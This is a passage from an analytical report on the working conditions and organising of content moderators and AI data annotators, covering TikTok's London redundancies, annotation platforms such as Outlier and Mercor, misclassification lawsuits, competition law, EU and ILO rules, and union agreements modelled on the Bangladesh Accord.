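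If Foxglove's account is right, chance is an unlikely explanation. If 11 members and five non-members had applied for five jobs and TikTok had picked names at random, non-members would have got all five jobs about once in 4,400 tries. Foxglove did not say how many people got the jobs, and TikTok presumably did not pick at random. The tribunal will also need to know when each analyst joined UTAW, because people who have just lost their jobs have a good reason to join a union.

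The four claimants were not in the bargaining unit for the August vote, but they had openly supported the vote. They wore union merchandise and put union banners on their profile pictures in Lark, TikTok's messaging system, so managers could easily have known they were supporters. Lynda Ouazar, one of the four, said managers began to question her performance only after she became active in the union.

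TikTok called the first claim baseless. It rejected the second as "baseless and inaccurate", according to Workplace Journal's *TikTok hit with second lawsuit over union member redundancies*. Both claims were still undecided in May 2026, and no judgment appears to have become public by early December.

New British rules may help unions at an earlier stage by giving them a right of access to workplaces. Days after the rules took effect, Google agreed to let the union Prospect speak to its British staff, according to Law360's *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules*. This is much less than recognition, but it could make organising less dependent on software that the employer controls, such as the chat channels that GlobalLogic restricted.

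### What TikTok's removal figures measure

TikTok's main evidence that it needs fewer moderators is the share of removals that it automates. That share was 91% in late 2025 (Wootton-Cane, *Why UK TikTok employees are considering legal action as whistleblowers speak out*). By the second quarter of 2026, it was more than 97% of over 188 million removed videos (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*).

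These figures show that people alone could not moderate TikTok. Human moderators could still have a lot of work, since 3% of 188 million videos is about 5.6 million, or 62,000 a day.

The 91% is the share of removed content that TikTok took down automatically, so it leaves out every harmful video that TikTok missed. TechRepublic's *Sacked TikTok UK Staff Launch Legal Action Over Union Vote Timing* incorrectly described it as the share of all rule-breaking content that TikTok removes automatically.

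Suppose users post 1,000 prohibited videos. The AI removes 485, moderators remove another 15, and 500 stay online. TikTok could correctly report that it had automated 97% of its removals, even though it had missed half of the prohibited videos. If it then dismissed the moderators and the AI did no better, the automated share would rise to 100% while 15 more prohibited videos stayed online. The AI can also raise the percentage by mistakenly deleting harmless videos, because those count as automated removals.

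The rise from 91% to more than 97% could therefore mean that the AI improved, that fewer people were looking for what it missed, or both. TikTok also says it removes over 99% of violating content before anyone reports it and more than 90% before anyone sees it. The second figure is a better measure of harm to users, but both again cover only what TikTok removed.

The moderators' evidence has gaps too. One told Wootton-Cane that the AI mistook a hand in the shape of a gun for a real gun, and that a model for detecting blood picked out stains on walls. These false alarms are a nuisance for users but don't leave harmful videos online. He also gave a more worrying example, in which users got past the AI by communicating in coded emojis. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, described another false alarm in *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* It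 said TikTok had penalised its educational content, apparently because the system reacted to keywords or themes regardless of the content's purpose.

These examples don't show how often the AI is wrong, or whether people would do better under the conditions at TikTok. One moderator said she was once expected to watch 1,200 videos a day, which allows 24 seconds each over eight hours. Foxglove says moderators often had as little as six seconds for a decision, and that software penalised them if they did not move the mouse or otherwise interact with the screen within fixed time limits. The moderators said they couldn't do the job properly at that speed. AI might do better than a moderator who has six seconds but worse than one who has a minute.

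Automation also benefits the moderators who remain. TikTok says its AI tools reduced their exposure to graphic content by 76% in a year. Berlin's government told Wapler that automatic filtering was important for protecting moderators' mental health, but that time limits and monitoring made the strain worse.

### What Parliament and Ofcom asked

In October 2025 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked TikTok for better evidence. Its chair, Chi Onwurah, asked how the threatened jobs supported moderation, whether TikTok had assessed the risks to users, and whether outside providers would take over the work, according to The Independent. Six months earlier, TikTok had stressed the importance of human moderators to the same committee.

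Ali Law, a TikTok policy director, replied on 7 November that the evidence suggested the changes would make moderation faster and more effective "through the use of AI, third parties and specialist teams". Law said the company's analysis showed that using AI would improve safety. But Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs' concerns over AI moderation* (2025) reported that TikTok did not share the data or the risk assessment behind this. Onwurah said the company had "come up empty" and warned of "a real risk to the lives of TikTok users". TikTok said these claims were inaccurate and pointed to its published removal figures.

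Onwurah's warning went beyond the evidence, since nobody had shown that the cuts were causing more harm. But only TikTok could have tested this properly. It could have had experienced reviewers check a random sample of all posts, including those it left online, without time pressure. The committee would have learned far more from comparing error rates in each language before and after the cuts than from the share of automated removals.

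Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has more power than the committee to get such information. When it demanded content moderation data from Meta, X and TikTok, the companies challenged it in court. They lost because they failed to show that the requests were disproportionately burdensome, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*. Ofcom may therefore learn things that Parliament could not, although the public may not see the data.

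### What direct employment changed

TikTok employed the London moderators itself, so it could not avoid responsibility for their dismissals. They could go straight to arguing about why they had lost their jobs, while the moderators in Nairobi first had to argue that Meta was their employer. Reinstatement would also be more practical in London than at Telus in Barcelona, because TikTok still has videos to moderate.

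TikTok's employees also tended to leave on better terms than contractors' staff. When TikTok cut jobs in Dublin in 2026, it created about 320 new posts and offered a lump sum that included a month's pay for each year of service, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026).

Although TikTok employed moderators directly, it gave some of the Berlin work to contractors and told Parliament that third parties would play a part in the new system. Wootton-Cane saw advertisements on TikTok's internal platform for moderators in Morocco, and London staff feared that other jobs would go to low-paid workers in Kenya and Ghana. If those workers want to bargain with TikTok, many will first have to deal with a contractor.

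Losing the London analysts could also affect the quality of the outsourced work, because their main job was to check it. The AI data operations team may have taken over those checks. If it has, and if it is true that no union member got a place on the team, the people who now check the moderators' work have seen what happened to colleagues who openly supported a union.

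## Freelance annotators on labelling platforms

Unlike TikTok's moderators, many annotators officially have no employer, because they find work through online platforms that treat them as self-employed. Outlier, a platform run by Scale AI, has more than 900,000 such freelancers, according to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026). That figure probably includes many people who rarely log in.

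The freelancers on these platforms range from students in Nairobi who label images to American doctors and lawyers who correct a chatbot's answers in their own field. Some want a second income. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes John, from Brighton, who noticed an Outlier advertisement in December 2024 while looking for extra money before starting a PhD in literature. Outlier invites people with strong credentials to "become the expert that AI learns from", but the work can be less impressive. *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* (Down, 2026) reported that Scale had paid tens of thousands of people for work that included combing through Instagram accounts and transcribing pornographic soundtracks.

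### How platforms admit, rank, pay and remove people

Applicants first have to prove their identity. Outlier uses a biometric check, which the privacy group noyb considers invasive. On 27 October 2026 noyb filed five complaints in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria, arguing that Outlier's identity checks and tracking break European data protection law. Scale rejected the allegations the next day, saying it discloses these practices and contributors agree to them (Popular AI, 2026, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*). No regulator had found wrongdoing by early November.

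Scale has a reason to check workers' identities. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* reports that sellers on a black market offer access to verified European accounts. The person who does a task may therefore not be the person who qualified for it. But the checks create risks for workers. After a data breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to train AI, workers filed at least seven lawsuits over its handling of their data. The Jerusalem Post reported that one lawsuit alleged the breach had exposed recorded job interviews, facial data and screenshots of workers' computers. Mercor denied wrongdoing.

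Annotators next complete training and tests, often for each new project. The platform's software then selects which tasks each annotator sees, based on information such as language, qualifications and past scores. GIZ's *Engineered precarities* (2026), which draws on more than 35 expert interviews, calls this algorithmic management and finds that it can involve harsh discipline and leave workers uncertain about their position.

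Platforms pay by the task or by the hour. SOMO explains that on sites that pay by the task, the worker may receive nothing unless the client approves the result. Platforms that pay by the hour can set a time limit for each task and pay less, or nothing, for any time beyond it.

Unpaid waiting for tasks also lowers the effective hourly wage. In a union survey of American data workers published by CWA, 66% spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for that time. The median worker had 29 paid hours a week at $15 an hour. Someone with those hours and that pay who also waited eight hours without pay would earn less than $12 an hour overall.

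A platform can remove annotators without formally dismissing them, by closing their accounts or no longer offering them tasks, and they may have no way to appeal. The research project Fairwork surveyed more than 700 platform workers. Du and Okolo report that none of the 15 platforms it examined did better than the "bare minimum" on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation.

### Why a strike is hard to call and easy to miss

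A strike organiser first has to find the other workers, but platform annotators usually work alone and often can't see who else is on a project. Some don't know which company they work for. According to an investigation that Du and Okolo cite, annotators in Kenya didn't know that their platform, Remotasks, belonged to Scale.

Combs, citing a study that Oxford Economics wrote for Scale, reported that annotators also often saw the work as a stepping stone in their careers. People who plan to move on have less reason to risk their accounts for better conditions next year.

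A strike may also be hard to distinguish from an ordinary drop in activity. In its *Privacy Policy*, Outlier describes itself as a platform that lets people "work when and where they want". Freelancers therefore have no shifts to miss, and someone who logs off in protest looks the same in the platform's records as someone on holiday.

Suppose a project needs 10,000 comparisons a day and 500 annotators do 20 each. If 100 of them strike, the project is short by 2,000 comparisons a day. The platform can ask the other 400 to do five more each or invite 100 people from its waiting list, and the client may never find out about the strike.

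A strike by specialists would be harder to hide. If a medical project has only 40 qualified heart specialists and 30 of them refuse to work, the platform can't replace them the same day. But a doctor who rates answers in the evenings has another income and can leave, so specialists may have the least reason to organise even though they have the most bargaining power.

### Mercor's pay cut on a project for Meta

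In November 2025 Mercor ended Musen, a large project for Meta in which contractors analysed videos for Instagram and Facebook. The reason given in an email was "project scope changes", according to Business Insider. More than 5,000 people worked on Musen at its peak. Mercor then offered contractors a similar project called Nova at $16 an hour, $5 less than before, according to Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*.

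Moving from Musen to Nova meant a pay cut of about 24%, or $150 a week for someone working 30 hours. Several contractors said they had recently heard that Musen would last until the end of the year. Mercor called some of the reported details inaccurate, without saying which, and stressed that its projects are temporary. According to VnExpress' *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, one contractor told Forbes, "You don't just dump thousands of people".

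Mercor closed one project and opened another at a lower rate, instead of cutting wages within a project. Each contractor had to accept the lower rate or go without the work. Mercor evidently still wanted people for similar work, so a joint refusal might have had some effect. But the contractors would have had to find one another within days, and an agreement to hold out for $21 could have caused them legal trouble.

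### The lawsuits over employment status

Misclassification means treating someone who is legally an employee as self-employed. In the United States, a misclassified worker can lose the minimum wage, overtime pay and breaks, while the company saves on wages and payroll taxes.

California presumes that a worker is an employee. Under its ABC test, a company can overcome this presumption only if it proves all of the following:

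1. It does not control or direct how the person works, either in the contract or in practice.
2. The work falls outside the company's usual business.
3. The person normally runs an independent business of the same kind.

Labelling platforms clearly have trouble meeting the second condition, because they sell data work. The third is also hard to meet, even when the annotator is a professional such as a doctor, because an independent medical practice is not a business in rating chatbots.

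Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker, sued Scale in San Francisco in December 2024. He alleged that Scale had promised workers $25 to $40 an hour but reduced or withheld payment when they went over its time limits, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). He also alleged that Scale's software took regular screenshots and that the company moved people to lower-paid projects without notice. Clarkson Law Firm, which brought the case, says in *AI Taskers and Trainers* that workers also described unpaid training.

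Scale disputed the claims but agreed to pay $12.5 million, and the court gave the settlement preliminary approval. The settlement covers people who worked for Scale, for the Outlier company Smart Ecosystem or through the staffing firm HireArt while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026, according to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*.

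King & Siegel, which represents workers in such cases, thinks Scale settled because it feared the ABC test. That is plausible, but companies also settle to avoid the cost of a trial. Scale did not admit liability, no court decided whether its annotators were employees, and the company does not appear to have agreed to change their status. In October 2026, San Francisco won more from a gig staffing company, which agreed to pay $2.3 million and treat all its Californian workers as employees, according to Law360's *Staffing App Will Pay $2.3M, Treat Drivers As Employees*.

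Employee status would not by itself end disputes about unpaid time. According to Gazetteer SF, one worker who said Scale had employed them full time also sued, alleging that its software failed to record time spent in meetings and on phone calls. The US Department of Labor dropped its investigation into Scale's practices in 2025, which left such claims mainly to private lawyers.

In another case against Scale, Schuster v. Scale AI, workers claim that violent and disturbing tasks caused depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder, according to Workforce Bulletin. AFP (2025) reported that plaintiffs described having to discuss with a chatbot how to poison or murder someone, among other tasks. Scale declined to comment on the cases, but said it warns people about sensitive content, lets them stop at any time and offers mental health resources and an anonymous hotline.

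The freedom to stop a task protects annotators if the platform pays for the time already spent and keeps offering them other work, but it protects them much less if an unfinished task earns nothing. Some distressing conversations may be necessary for safety testing, but that leaves open who should bear the psychological harm.

Clarkson brought a similar misclassification case in May 2025 against Surge AI, another company that supplies annotators to Meta and OpenAI. The annotators want the minimum wage, overtime and breaks, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025). They also accuse Surge of closely controlling their work and not paying them for the training and tests required before a project. Dzieza, in *Another AI data annotation company gets sued*, noted that both problems had been systemic in the industry two years earlier.

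On 8 May 2026, a worker named White sued Mercor in a federal court in Texas, claiming that it had misclassified more than 30,000 people, according to Koo's *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (2026). Federal wage law has no ABC test. Courts instead consider the whole relationship to decide whether the worker is really in business for themselves. Relevant facts include who controls the schedule, whether the worker can make a profit through good management, how long the relationship lasts and whether the work is central to the company, according to Lore's *New Texas Lawsuit Targets AI Company for Misclassifying 1099 Workers*. A platform has a better chance under this test than in California because it can point out that annotators choose their hours and may work for its rivals.

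In June Mercor asked the judge to send the dispute to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). Arbitration is a private procedure that often requires each worker to bring a separate claim. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that employers can enforce agreements requiring individual arbitration even when workers want to sue together. If Mercor succeeds, the case could cover one person instead of 30,000. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether annotators at Scale, Surge or Mercor are employees.

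Even a clear victory in California would not give annotators a federal right to bargain. The National Labor Relations Act excludes independent contractors, and the National Labor Relations Board uses its own test to decide who is one. Annotators could therefore count as employees under the state's minimum wage law and still fail to get a union election.

### When bargaining becomes price fixing

Suppose 500 annotators agree in a chat group not to work for less than $20 an hour. If they are employees, this is ordinary union activity. If they are independent businesses, as their contracts say, it resembles an agreement between 500 firms to fix a price, which American competition law forbids.

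Antitrust law has been applied even to self-employed people with very little market power. In 1983 about 100 self-employed lawyers in Washington, who represented defendants too poor to pay, stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled in FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association that the boycott was illegal price fixing, even though the lawyers argued that low fees harmed their clients' defence. If annotators strike over pay and argue that low pay makes AI less safe, a court could reject their argument too.

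American competition law has a labour exemption that allows workers to act together over wages, provided that they act in their own interest and don't conspire with businesses. Congress created the exemption in 1914 and strengthened it in 1932. It clearly covers employees, but in 1942 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to fishermen who sold their catch as independent businesses.

Annotators have a better argument than the fishermen, because they sell their labour and not a product. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that the exemption could protect jockeys in Puerto Rico who had refused to race for low pay, even if they were independent contractors, because the dispute was about compensation for their work. But the ruling binds courts only in Puerto Rico and four New England states.

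In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission said it would not pursue independent contractors, including gig workers, for organising over pay and conditions. A later Commission can take a different view, and the statement doesn't prevent a private company from suing. So annotators in California or Texas would still take some legal risk by agreeing on a minimum rate, although a platform might hesitate to bring such an unpopular case.

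The exemption also gives annotators much less than union recognition would. It can protect them from punishment for making an agreement with each other, but it does not require the platform to negotiate or stop it from closing the organisers' accounts. Independent contractors generally cannot complain to the Board about retaliation, as GlobalLogic's raters could.

### What the European and international rules add

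Competition law also hindered collective bargaining by freelancers in the European Union. In 2014 the EU's highest court ruled that a union agreement on fees for self-employed musicians was not automatically exempt from competition law, unless the musicians were self-employed in name only. In 2022 the European Commission issued guidelines that reduced the legal risk of collective bargaining for the solo self-employed, meaning people who mainly sell their own labour and employ nobody.

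Under these guidelines, EU competition law does not prohibit solo self-employed people from bargaining collectively with the digital platform they work through. That includes online work, so annotators qualify if the platform organises their work. The guidelines also protect people who earn at least half their income from one client, or who work side by side with employees. The Commission will generally not intervene when freelancers bargain with a company that has at least ten staff or more than €2 million in annual turnover. A joint refusal to work can be lawful if it is necessary and proportionate for reaching an agreement.

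European annotators are therefore in a much safer legal position than American ones, but the guidelines do not oblige platforms to negotiate with them. The guidelines also do not bind courts, which ultimately decide what competition law means.

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further. *Data Laws at Work* (2025) places it alongside the EU's data protection and AI laws, which have made the EU a model for legislators elsewhere who want to give workers digital rights. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The directive covers online platforms wherever they have their headquarters, provided people do the work in the EU and the platform uses automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them.

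In outline, the directive lets an annotator challenge their employment status by presenting facts that suggest the platform directs and controls the work, as national law defines this. The platform then has to prove that the annotator is genuinely self-employed. If it can't, the annotator gains the rights of an employee, including collective bargaining. Time limits, screenshots and compulsory guidelines would help an Outlier worker's case, while the freedom to choose hours and refuse tasks would help Scale's.

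Other parts of the directive protect people who are genuinely self-employed. A human must decide whether to suspend or close an account, and the platform must explain the decision. The platform may not use data to predict whether someone will join a union. It must also give workers a private way to contact one another and their representatives. This could be the most useful provision for organisers, who struggle to find other people on the same platform.

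The directive bans platforms from identifying a worker by searching a database of many people's biometric data, but comparing a worker with their own stored photograph can remain lawful, so the directive doesn't settle the dispute over Outlier's biometric checks. The complaints from noyb rely on general data protection law instead.

The directive also does little for annotators in countries that missed the deadline, because individuals generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company until their country has turned it into law. It doesn't protect annotators working outside the EU, such as someone in Nairobi, even if the client is in Paris.

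The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions write labour rules together, adopted a standard on platform work in 2026 that could help in Kenya. Its members had agreed in June 2025 that the standard should be a binding convention with a non-binding recommendation, and that it should cover online workers whatever their employment status. But a convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and ILO conventions normally take effect a year after the second ratification, so no annotator could rely on this one by December 2026.

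| Rule | Does it reach online annotators? | Must the platform bargain? |
|---|---|---|
| US labour exemption | Employees, yes; freelancers only in some courts so far | No |
| EU guidelines of 2022 | Yes, when they bargain with a platform that organises their work | No |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Yes, for work in the EU, once national law applies it | Only if annotators count as employees and national law requires bargaining |
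| ILO standard of 2026 | Yes, in countries that ratify the convention | Depends on the national law that puts it into effect |

### Organising without an employer

*The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) describes the mutual aid networks, cooperatives and online forums that American gig workers have built because labour law makes it so difficult to form a conventional union. The paper's own 44 interviews included only two organisers at platform companies, so they offer little evidence on how well these alternatives work for annotators.

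In Kenya, annotators formed the Data Labelers Association. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to spend eight hours a day annotating pornography frame by frame. He then worked a second job, exchanging sexual messages under invented personas with people who seemed to be looking for company. He told Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, that the work had given him insomnia and damaged his marriage.

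The association wants better pay and benefits, mental health care and an end to strict non-disclosure agreements. In February 2026 it held one of its largest events, at the Nairobi Arboretum, where it signed up members and helped them tell their stories. Members don't need to have an employer, so they can stay in the association if they lose a project.

So far the association has mainly gained members and public attention. It does not appear to have won a pay rise or signed an agreement with a platform, and it can't promise members that a platform will change anything. Public testimony is still useful to annotators whose contracts discourage them from talking, and Kenyan journalists and lawyers now have an organisation to contact.

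Turkopticon has a narrower purpose, and there is better evidence that it works. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, clients can reject finished work without paying for it, and workers can't rate clients on the site in return. Turkopticon, which two researchers launched in 2008, lets workers do this independently. Workers originally scored clients on how well they communicated, how generously and promptly they paid, and how fairly they accepted or rejected work. Other workers could see the scores while choosing tasks.

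The economists Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov tested the effect of clients' reputations in *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (2020). They did tasks for clients with different ratings and earned about 40% more per hour from those with good reputations, partly because those clients rejected less of their work. In another experiment, they posed as clients and found that a good reputation got them work faster with no loss of quality, which gives clients a reason to care about their ratings.

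Workers who use the ratings do gain, but this doesn't mean Turkopticon raised pay across Mechanical Turk by 40%. Some of the gain comes from choosing better clients, and there may not be enough good tasks for everyone. Turkopticon has also helped workers organise against poor treatment, and so did Dynamo, a related site where they planned joint campaigns. Neither has obtained a collective agreement with Amazon.

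The method would be hard to copy on Outlier or at Mercor. Workers on Mechanical Turk can see who posted a task and choose a different task, while platforms that manage projects often hide the client behind a codename and decide who gets the work. Annotators on these platforms can warn one another about the platform, but they may not know which AI company to avoid.

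## Organising across borders and agreements that bind the client

Some companies threaten to move the contract to another country when moderators complain or try to organise, according to UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens*. UNI, a federation of service workers' unions in 150 countries, has helped moderators' unions work together across borders and has signed an agreement with one of the largest contractors. But no AI or platform company appears to have signed a contract with unions that covers its contractors' data workers. The closest model for such a contract comes from clothing factories in Bangladesh.

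### An alliance of moderators' unions

The Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators began in Nairobi on 30 April 2025. Moderators belong to it through their national unions. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators*, citing The Verge, lists the first members as unions from Colombia, Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, the Philippines, Poland, Portugal, Tunisia and Turkey.

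The global alliance of content moderators wants to bargain with technology companies as well as their contractors. In UNI Global Union's *Content moderators launch first-ever global alliance* (2025), a Telus worker in Turkey said that talking to the contractor was not enough, because when moderators complained about their conditions, managers replied that TikTok, the client, required those conditions. UNI says Telus fired union activists from its TikTok work in Turkey earlier that year.

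In June 2025 the alliance called on companies including TikTok, Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI to adopt eight protocols throughout their supply chains, as UNI Global Union's *Global content moderators alliance demands Mental Health Protocols in Tech supply chain* (2025) announced. In outline, they are:

1. Moderators see graphic material for at most one hour a day and five hours a week, with blurring or in greyscale where possible.
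2. They have no quotas for graphic material, and they can challenge decisions that software makes about their pay or dismissal.
3. They and their managers receive paid training on trauma every year, and non-disclosure agreements leave them free to discuss working conditions.
4. Counselling is independent of the employer and continues for at least two years after the job ends.
5. Contracts are permanent and pay a living wage.
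6. Elected health and safety committees carry out regular audits.
7. Where possible, migrants' work permits do not depend on a single employer.
8. Contractors recognise unions and bargain with them.

The protocols depend on one another. Some moderators already had a tool that blurred disturbing images, but they switched it off because they could not label blurred images precisely enough to meet their targets. Two others could avoid graphic material, but then they received few or no tasks and were not paid for the time without work.

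The limit on exposure also depends on the client. Suppose a client sends a contractor 200 hours of graphic video a week. Five people could review it in 40-hour weeks, but with a limit of five hours a week each, it would take 40 people. Together they would have another 1,400 working hours to fill each week, so the contractor would need enough milder work from the same client or another one to fill them.

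No company appears to have adopted the eight protocols by December 2026. They may also cover fewer jobs than UNI expected. UNI argued in its report that AI could not replace human judgement in moderation, but nine months later Meta announced that AI would take over much of this work.

### Data Workers United

Data Workers United is open to annotators and raters as well as moderators. More than 100 people attended its first event, held online in late November 2026, according to Dachwitz's *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (2026).

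Data workers from countries including Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Kenya and the United States run the initiative with the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and Superrr. DAIR publishes data workers' own accounts of their jobs, and Superrr, a Berlin organisation, has supported works councils at TikTok and Meta. The money comes from The Collaborative for AI in the Public Interest, a philanthropic organisation in the network of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, and his wife, Pam.

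Over the next two years, the initiative plans to build a network that offers training, contact with other data workers and help with labour disputes. The organisers are considering a global congress in autumn 2027. At the first event, one participant asked how to organise where there was no community yet. An experienced worker from Venezuela advised people to first break their isolation by talking to others and collecting information.

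This could be especially useful to freelancers on labelling platforms, who often can't see who else is on a project. But Data Workers United is not a union and can't make a company negotiate. It also depends on a donor, which lets it start work before it has many members, but it could lose that funding if the donor's priorities change.

### A map of Africa's contractors

Organisers need to know where the work goes if they want to follow it. For *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, researchers in Switzerland worked for seven months with leaders of the African Content Moderators Union, which Nairobi moderators had founded in 2023. They mapped 17 firms, using company websites and the union members' knowledge of the industry. The union also sent out a questionnaire, which 81 people answered.

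The study reports that the industry operates in 43 of Africa's 55 countries, based on the ten firms that had active operations on the continent. Such firms often run call centres and other services too, so an office in a country doesn't prove that anyone there labels data. Some of the company sizes are also clearly wrong. The study lists more than three million employees for Africashore and 410,000 for Teleperformance Nigeria, which is close to Teleperformance's worldwide total.

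The questionnaire is more useful for understanding what former moderators in Kenya experienced. Of the 63 people who answered a question about problems at work, 52 feared reprisals for speaking up and 42 mentioned strict confidentiality agreements. Of the 58 who answered a question about pay, 47 earned $500 a month or less, compared with average Kenyan earnings of $590.

These answers show that people met the same problems at more than one contractor, which can help the union choose its demands. They don't measure how common the problems are among African data workers, and the study does not claim that they do. The union found respondents through its own network, and 83% of them were out of work. Almost everyone who gave a location was in Kenya, and about 70% of those who named an employer had worked at Sama. Only three respondents had worked solely as labellers, so the results provide very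 little evidence about annotation.

The study also reports that problems with the local government have kept the union from registering formally. Without registration, the union cannot get independent funding, and a collective agreement would probably be difficult to sign or enforce even if a contractor wanted one.

European data protection law can help workers get past some of the secrecy. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux et al., 2026) describes how moderators in Kenya and Nigeria used it to request the personal data contractors held about them. The law normally gives a company one month to reply. The moderators obtained documents such as employment contracts and non-disclosure agreements that nobody had given them before. The method requires a legal link between the contractor and Europe, so it may not work against a firm that operates only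 in Africa.

### The global agreement with Teleperformance

Teleperformance, a French contractor now called TP, signed a global agreement with UNI on 1 December 2022. It covered 440,000 employees in 88 countries, according to UNI Global Union (2022). Less than two months earlier, TIME and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ) had published an investigation into the conditions of TP's TikTok moderators in Colombia.

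TP promised to respect the right to organise, be open about how it monitors its staff and give union representatives access to them. Nearshore Americas' *Breakdown* describes the agreement's complaints procedure. A complaint starts with local managers and can move up to the country manager, then to UNI and TP's head office, and then to a committee with two members from each side. If the committee can't settle it, the parties can try mediation and finally binding arbitration. The procedure doesn't cover disputes about collective agreements.

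In return, UNI accepted limits on its campaigning. It must tell TP before publishing damaging information about employment issues, and give the company a reasonable time to resolve a dispute before taking legal action. It also agreed to remove negative news about TP from its website "without delay". These limits do not necessarily apply to UNI's member unions or to TP's workers.

UNI and TP then had to negotiate the details country by country, beginning with Colombia, El Salvador, Jamaica, Poland and Romania, where TP had more than 50,000 workers, according to UNI Global Union (2023). According to TBIJ's *Teleperformance signs ‘historic agreement’ allowing Colombian workers to unionise* (2023), the Colombian agreement guaranteed 40,000 people the right to form a union and gave organisers access to their workplaces. By 2025 TP's moderators in Colombia also had a collective agreement, one of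 the few that cover data workers at a contractor. Moderators in Portugal and Kenya were still organising.

In Ireland, TP recognised the CWU, the union that Covalen refused to recognise. TP promised to bargain once 40% of its employees had joined, according to UNI Global Union's *Global agreement in action*. Irish law allowed both companies to refuse, so the global agreement probably explains why TP did not.

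The three-year agreement has expired. In July 2026 a group of TP's shareholders and American public officials wrote that its renewal was unresolved, mainly because of a disagreement over whether it would apply in the United States. Their letter, published as the New York City Comptroller's *Letter to Teleperformance from Financial Officers re* (2026), urged TP to renew the agreement and include its American staff. The American union CWA says TP refuses to do so. According to Unifor (2026), unions in several countries were still campaigning for a renewal on 15 October, and TP does not appear to have signed one by early December.

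The agreement bound only the contractor, even while it was in force. TikTok could have taken its work away from TP in Colombia without breaking any promise to the moderators there. TP also competes with contractors that have accepted no such obligations, such as Telus, which lists unionisation as a business risk in its annual report.

### How unions bound the buyers in Bangladesh

Clothing brands usually buy from factories they don't own, much as AI companies buy data work from contractors. On 24 April 2013, Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed several clothing factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Cracks had appeared the day before, but managers ordered workers back inside.

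Within weeks, UNI and another global federation, IndustriALL, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with dozens of brands. More than 200 companies eventually joined. The table shows the Accord's main terms and what they might look like in data work.

| Term | Bangladesh accord | Possible version for data work |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Brands and unions sign, and brands require their factories to take part | AI companies and unions sign, and AI companies require their contractors to take part |
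| Inspection | Independent engineers inspect factories and publish the results | Independent inspectors interview workers and check pay, targets and exposure to graphic material |
| Cost | Brands agree terms that let factories afford the repairs | Clients pay prices that cover the agreed standards |
| Duty to stay | For two years, brands maintain their orders at main factories that comply, if this is commercially viable | Clients keep sending work to contractors that comply |
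| Duty to leave | Brands stop buying from factories that refuse repairs | Clients stop using contractors that refuse to improve |
| Enforcement | Unions can take a brand to arbitration and enforce the award in its home country's courts | The same |

The accord covered about 1,600 factories and two million workers. In its first five years, factories fixed about 85% of the hazards inspectors found, although many missed their deadlines. In 2016 the unions took two brands to arbitration for not doing enough to get their suppliers' factories repaired. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million. The accord did not set wages, but it made factories much safer. A successor agreement now covers Pakistan as well.

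In its dispute with Sama in Nairobi, Meta said Sama had failed to meet its standards but did not say which ones. Under a similar accord, an inspector would have had to identify the failure, and Sama would have had time to correct it. If Meta had left anyway, the unions could have sought compensation for the 1,108 employees facing redundancy.

### How far the comparison holds

Clothing production is harder to move than data work. A brand that leaves Bangladesh needs factories elsewhere with access to a port and enough machines and skilled workers, and few countries could match Bangladesh's prices at the same scale. A labelling project needs little more than computers and an internet connection. When Google ended its contract with Appen, advertisements for new raters appeared within six days. Moderation in Amharic or Catalan is harder to move than most data work because fewer people can do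 it.

An accord that covered only Kenya would therefore give clients a reason to leave Kenya. To prevent this, the accord would have to apply wherever the client buys data work. TP's resistance to including the United States suggests that clients would strongly oppose this.

AI companies can also automate much of the work, so they are unlikely to promise a fixed amount of it. They could instead promise a share of the remaining human work to each contractor that meets the standards. Suppose a client cuts its human rating from one million hours a year to 400,000. A contractor with a guaranteed 20% share would go from 200,000 hours to 80,000. It would remain a supplier but need 60% fewer raters, so the agreement would also have to make the client pay towards severance.

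It may be even harder to get clients to sign. Unions had proposed a similar safety agreement in Bangladesh before Rana Plaza collapsed. It needed four brands to take effect, but only PVH and Tchibo signed in 2012. No other brand joined even after a fire at the Tazreen factory killed more than 110 people that November. Most brands signed only after the much larger disaster at Rana Plaza. The harm to moderators is mainly psychological, spread over many workplaces and partly hidden by non-disclosure agreements, so it is less likely to put clients under the same pressure.

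Even after Rana Plaza, Walmart and Gap refused to join the accord and helped set up a separate programme that gave unions less power. Gap objected to the legal liability. Most of the large AI companies are also American, and their lawyers would probably raise the same objection.

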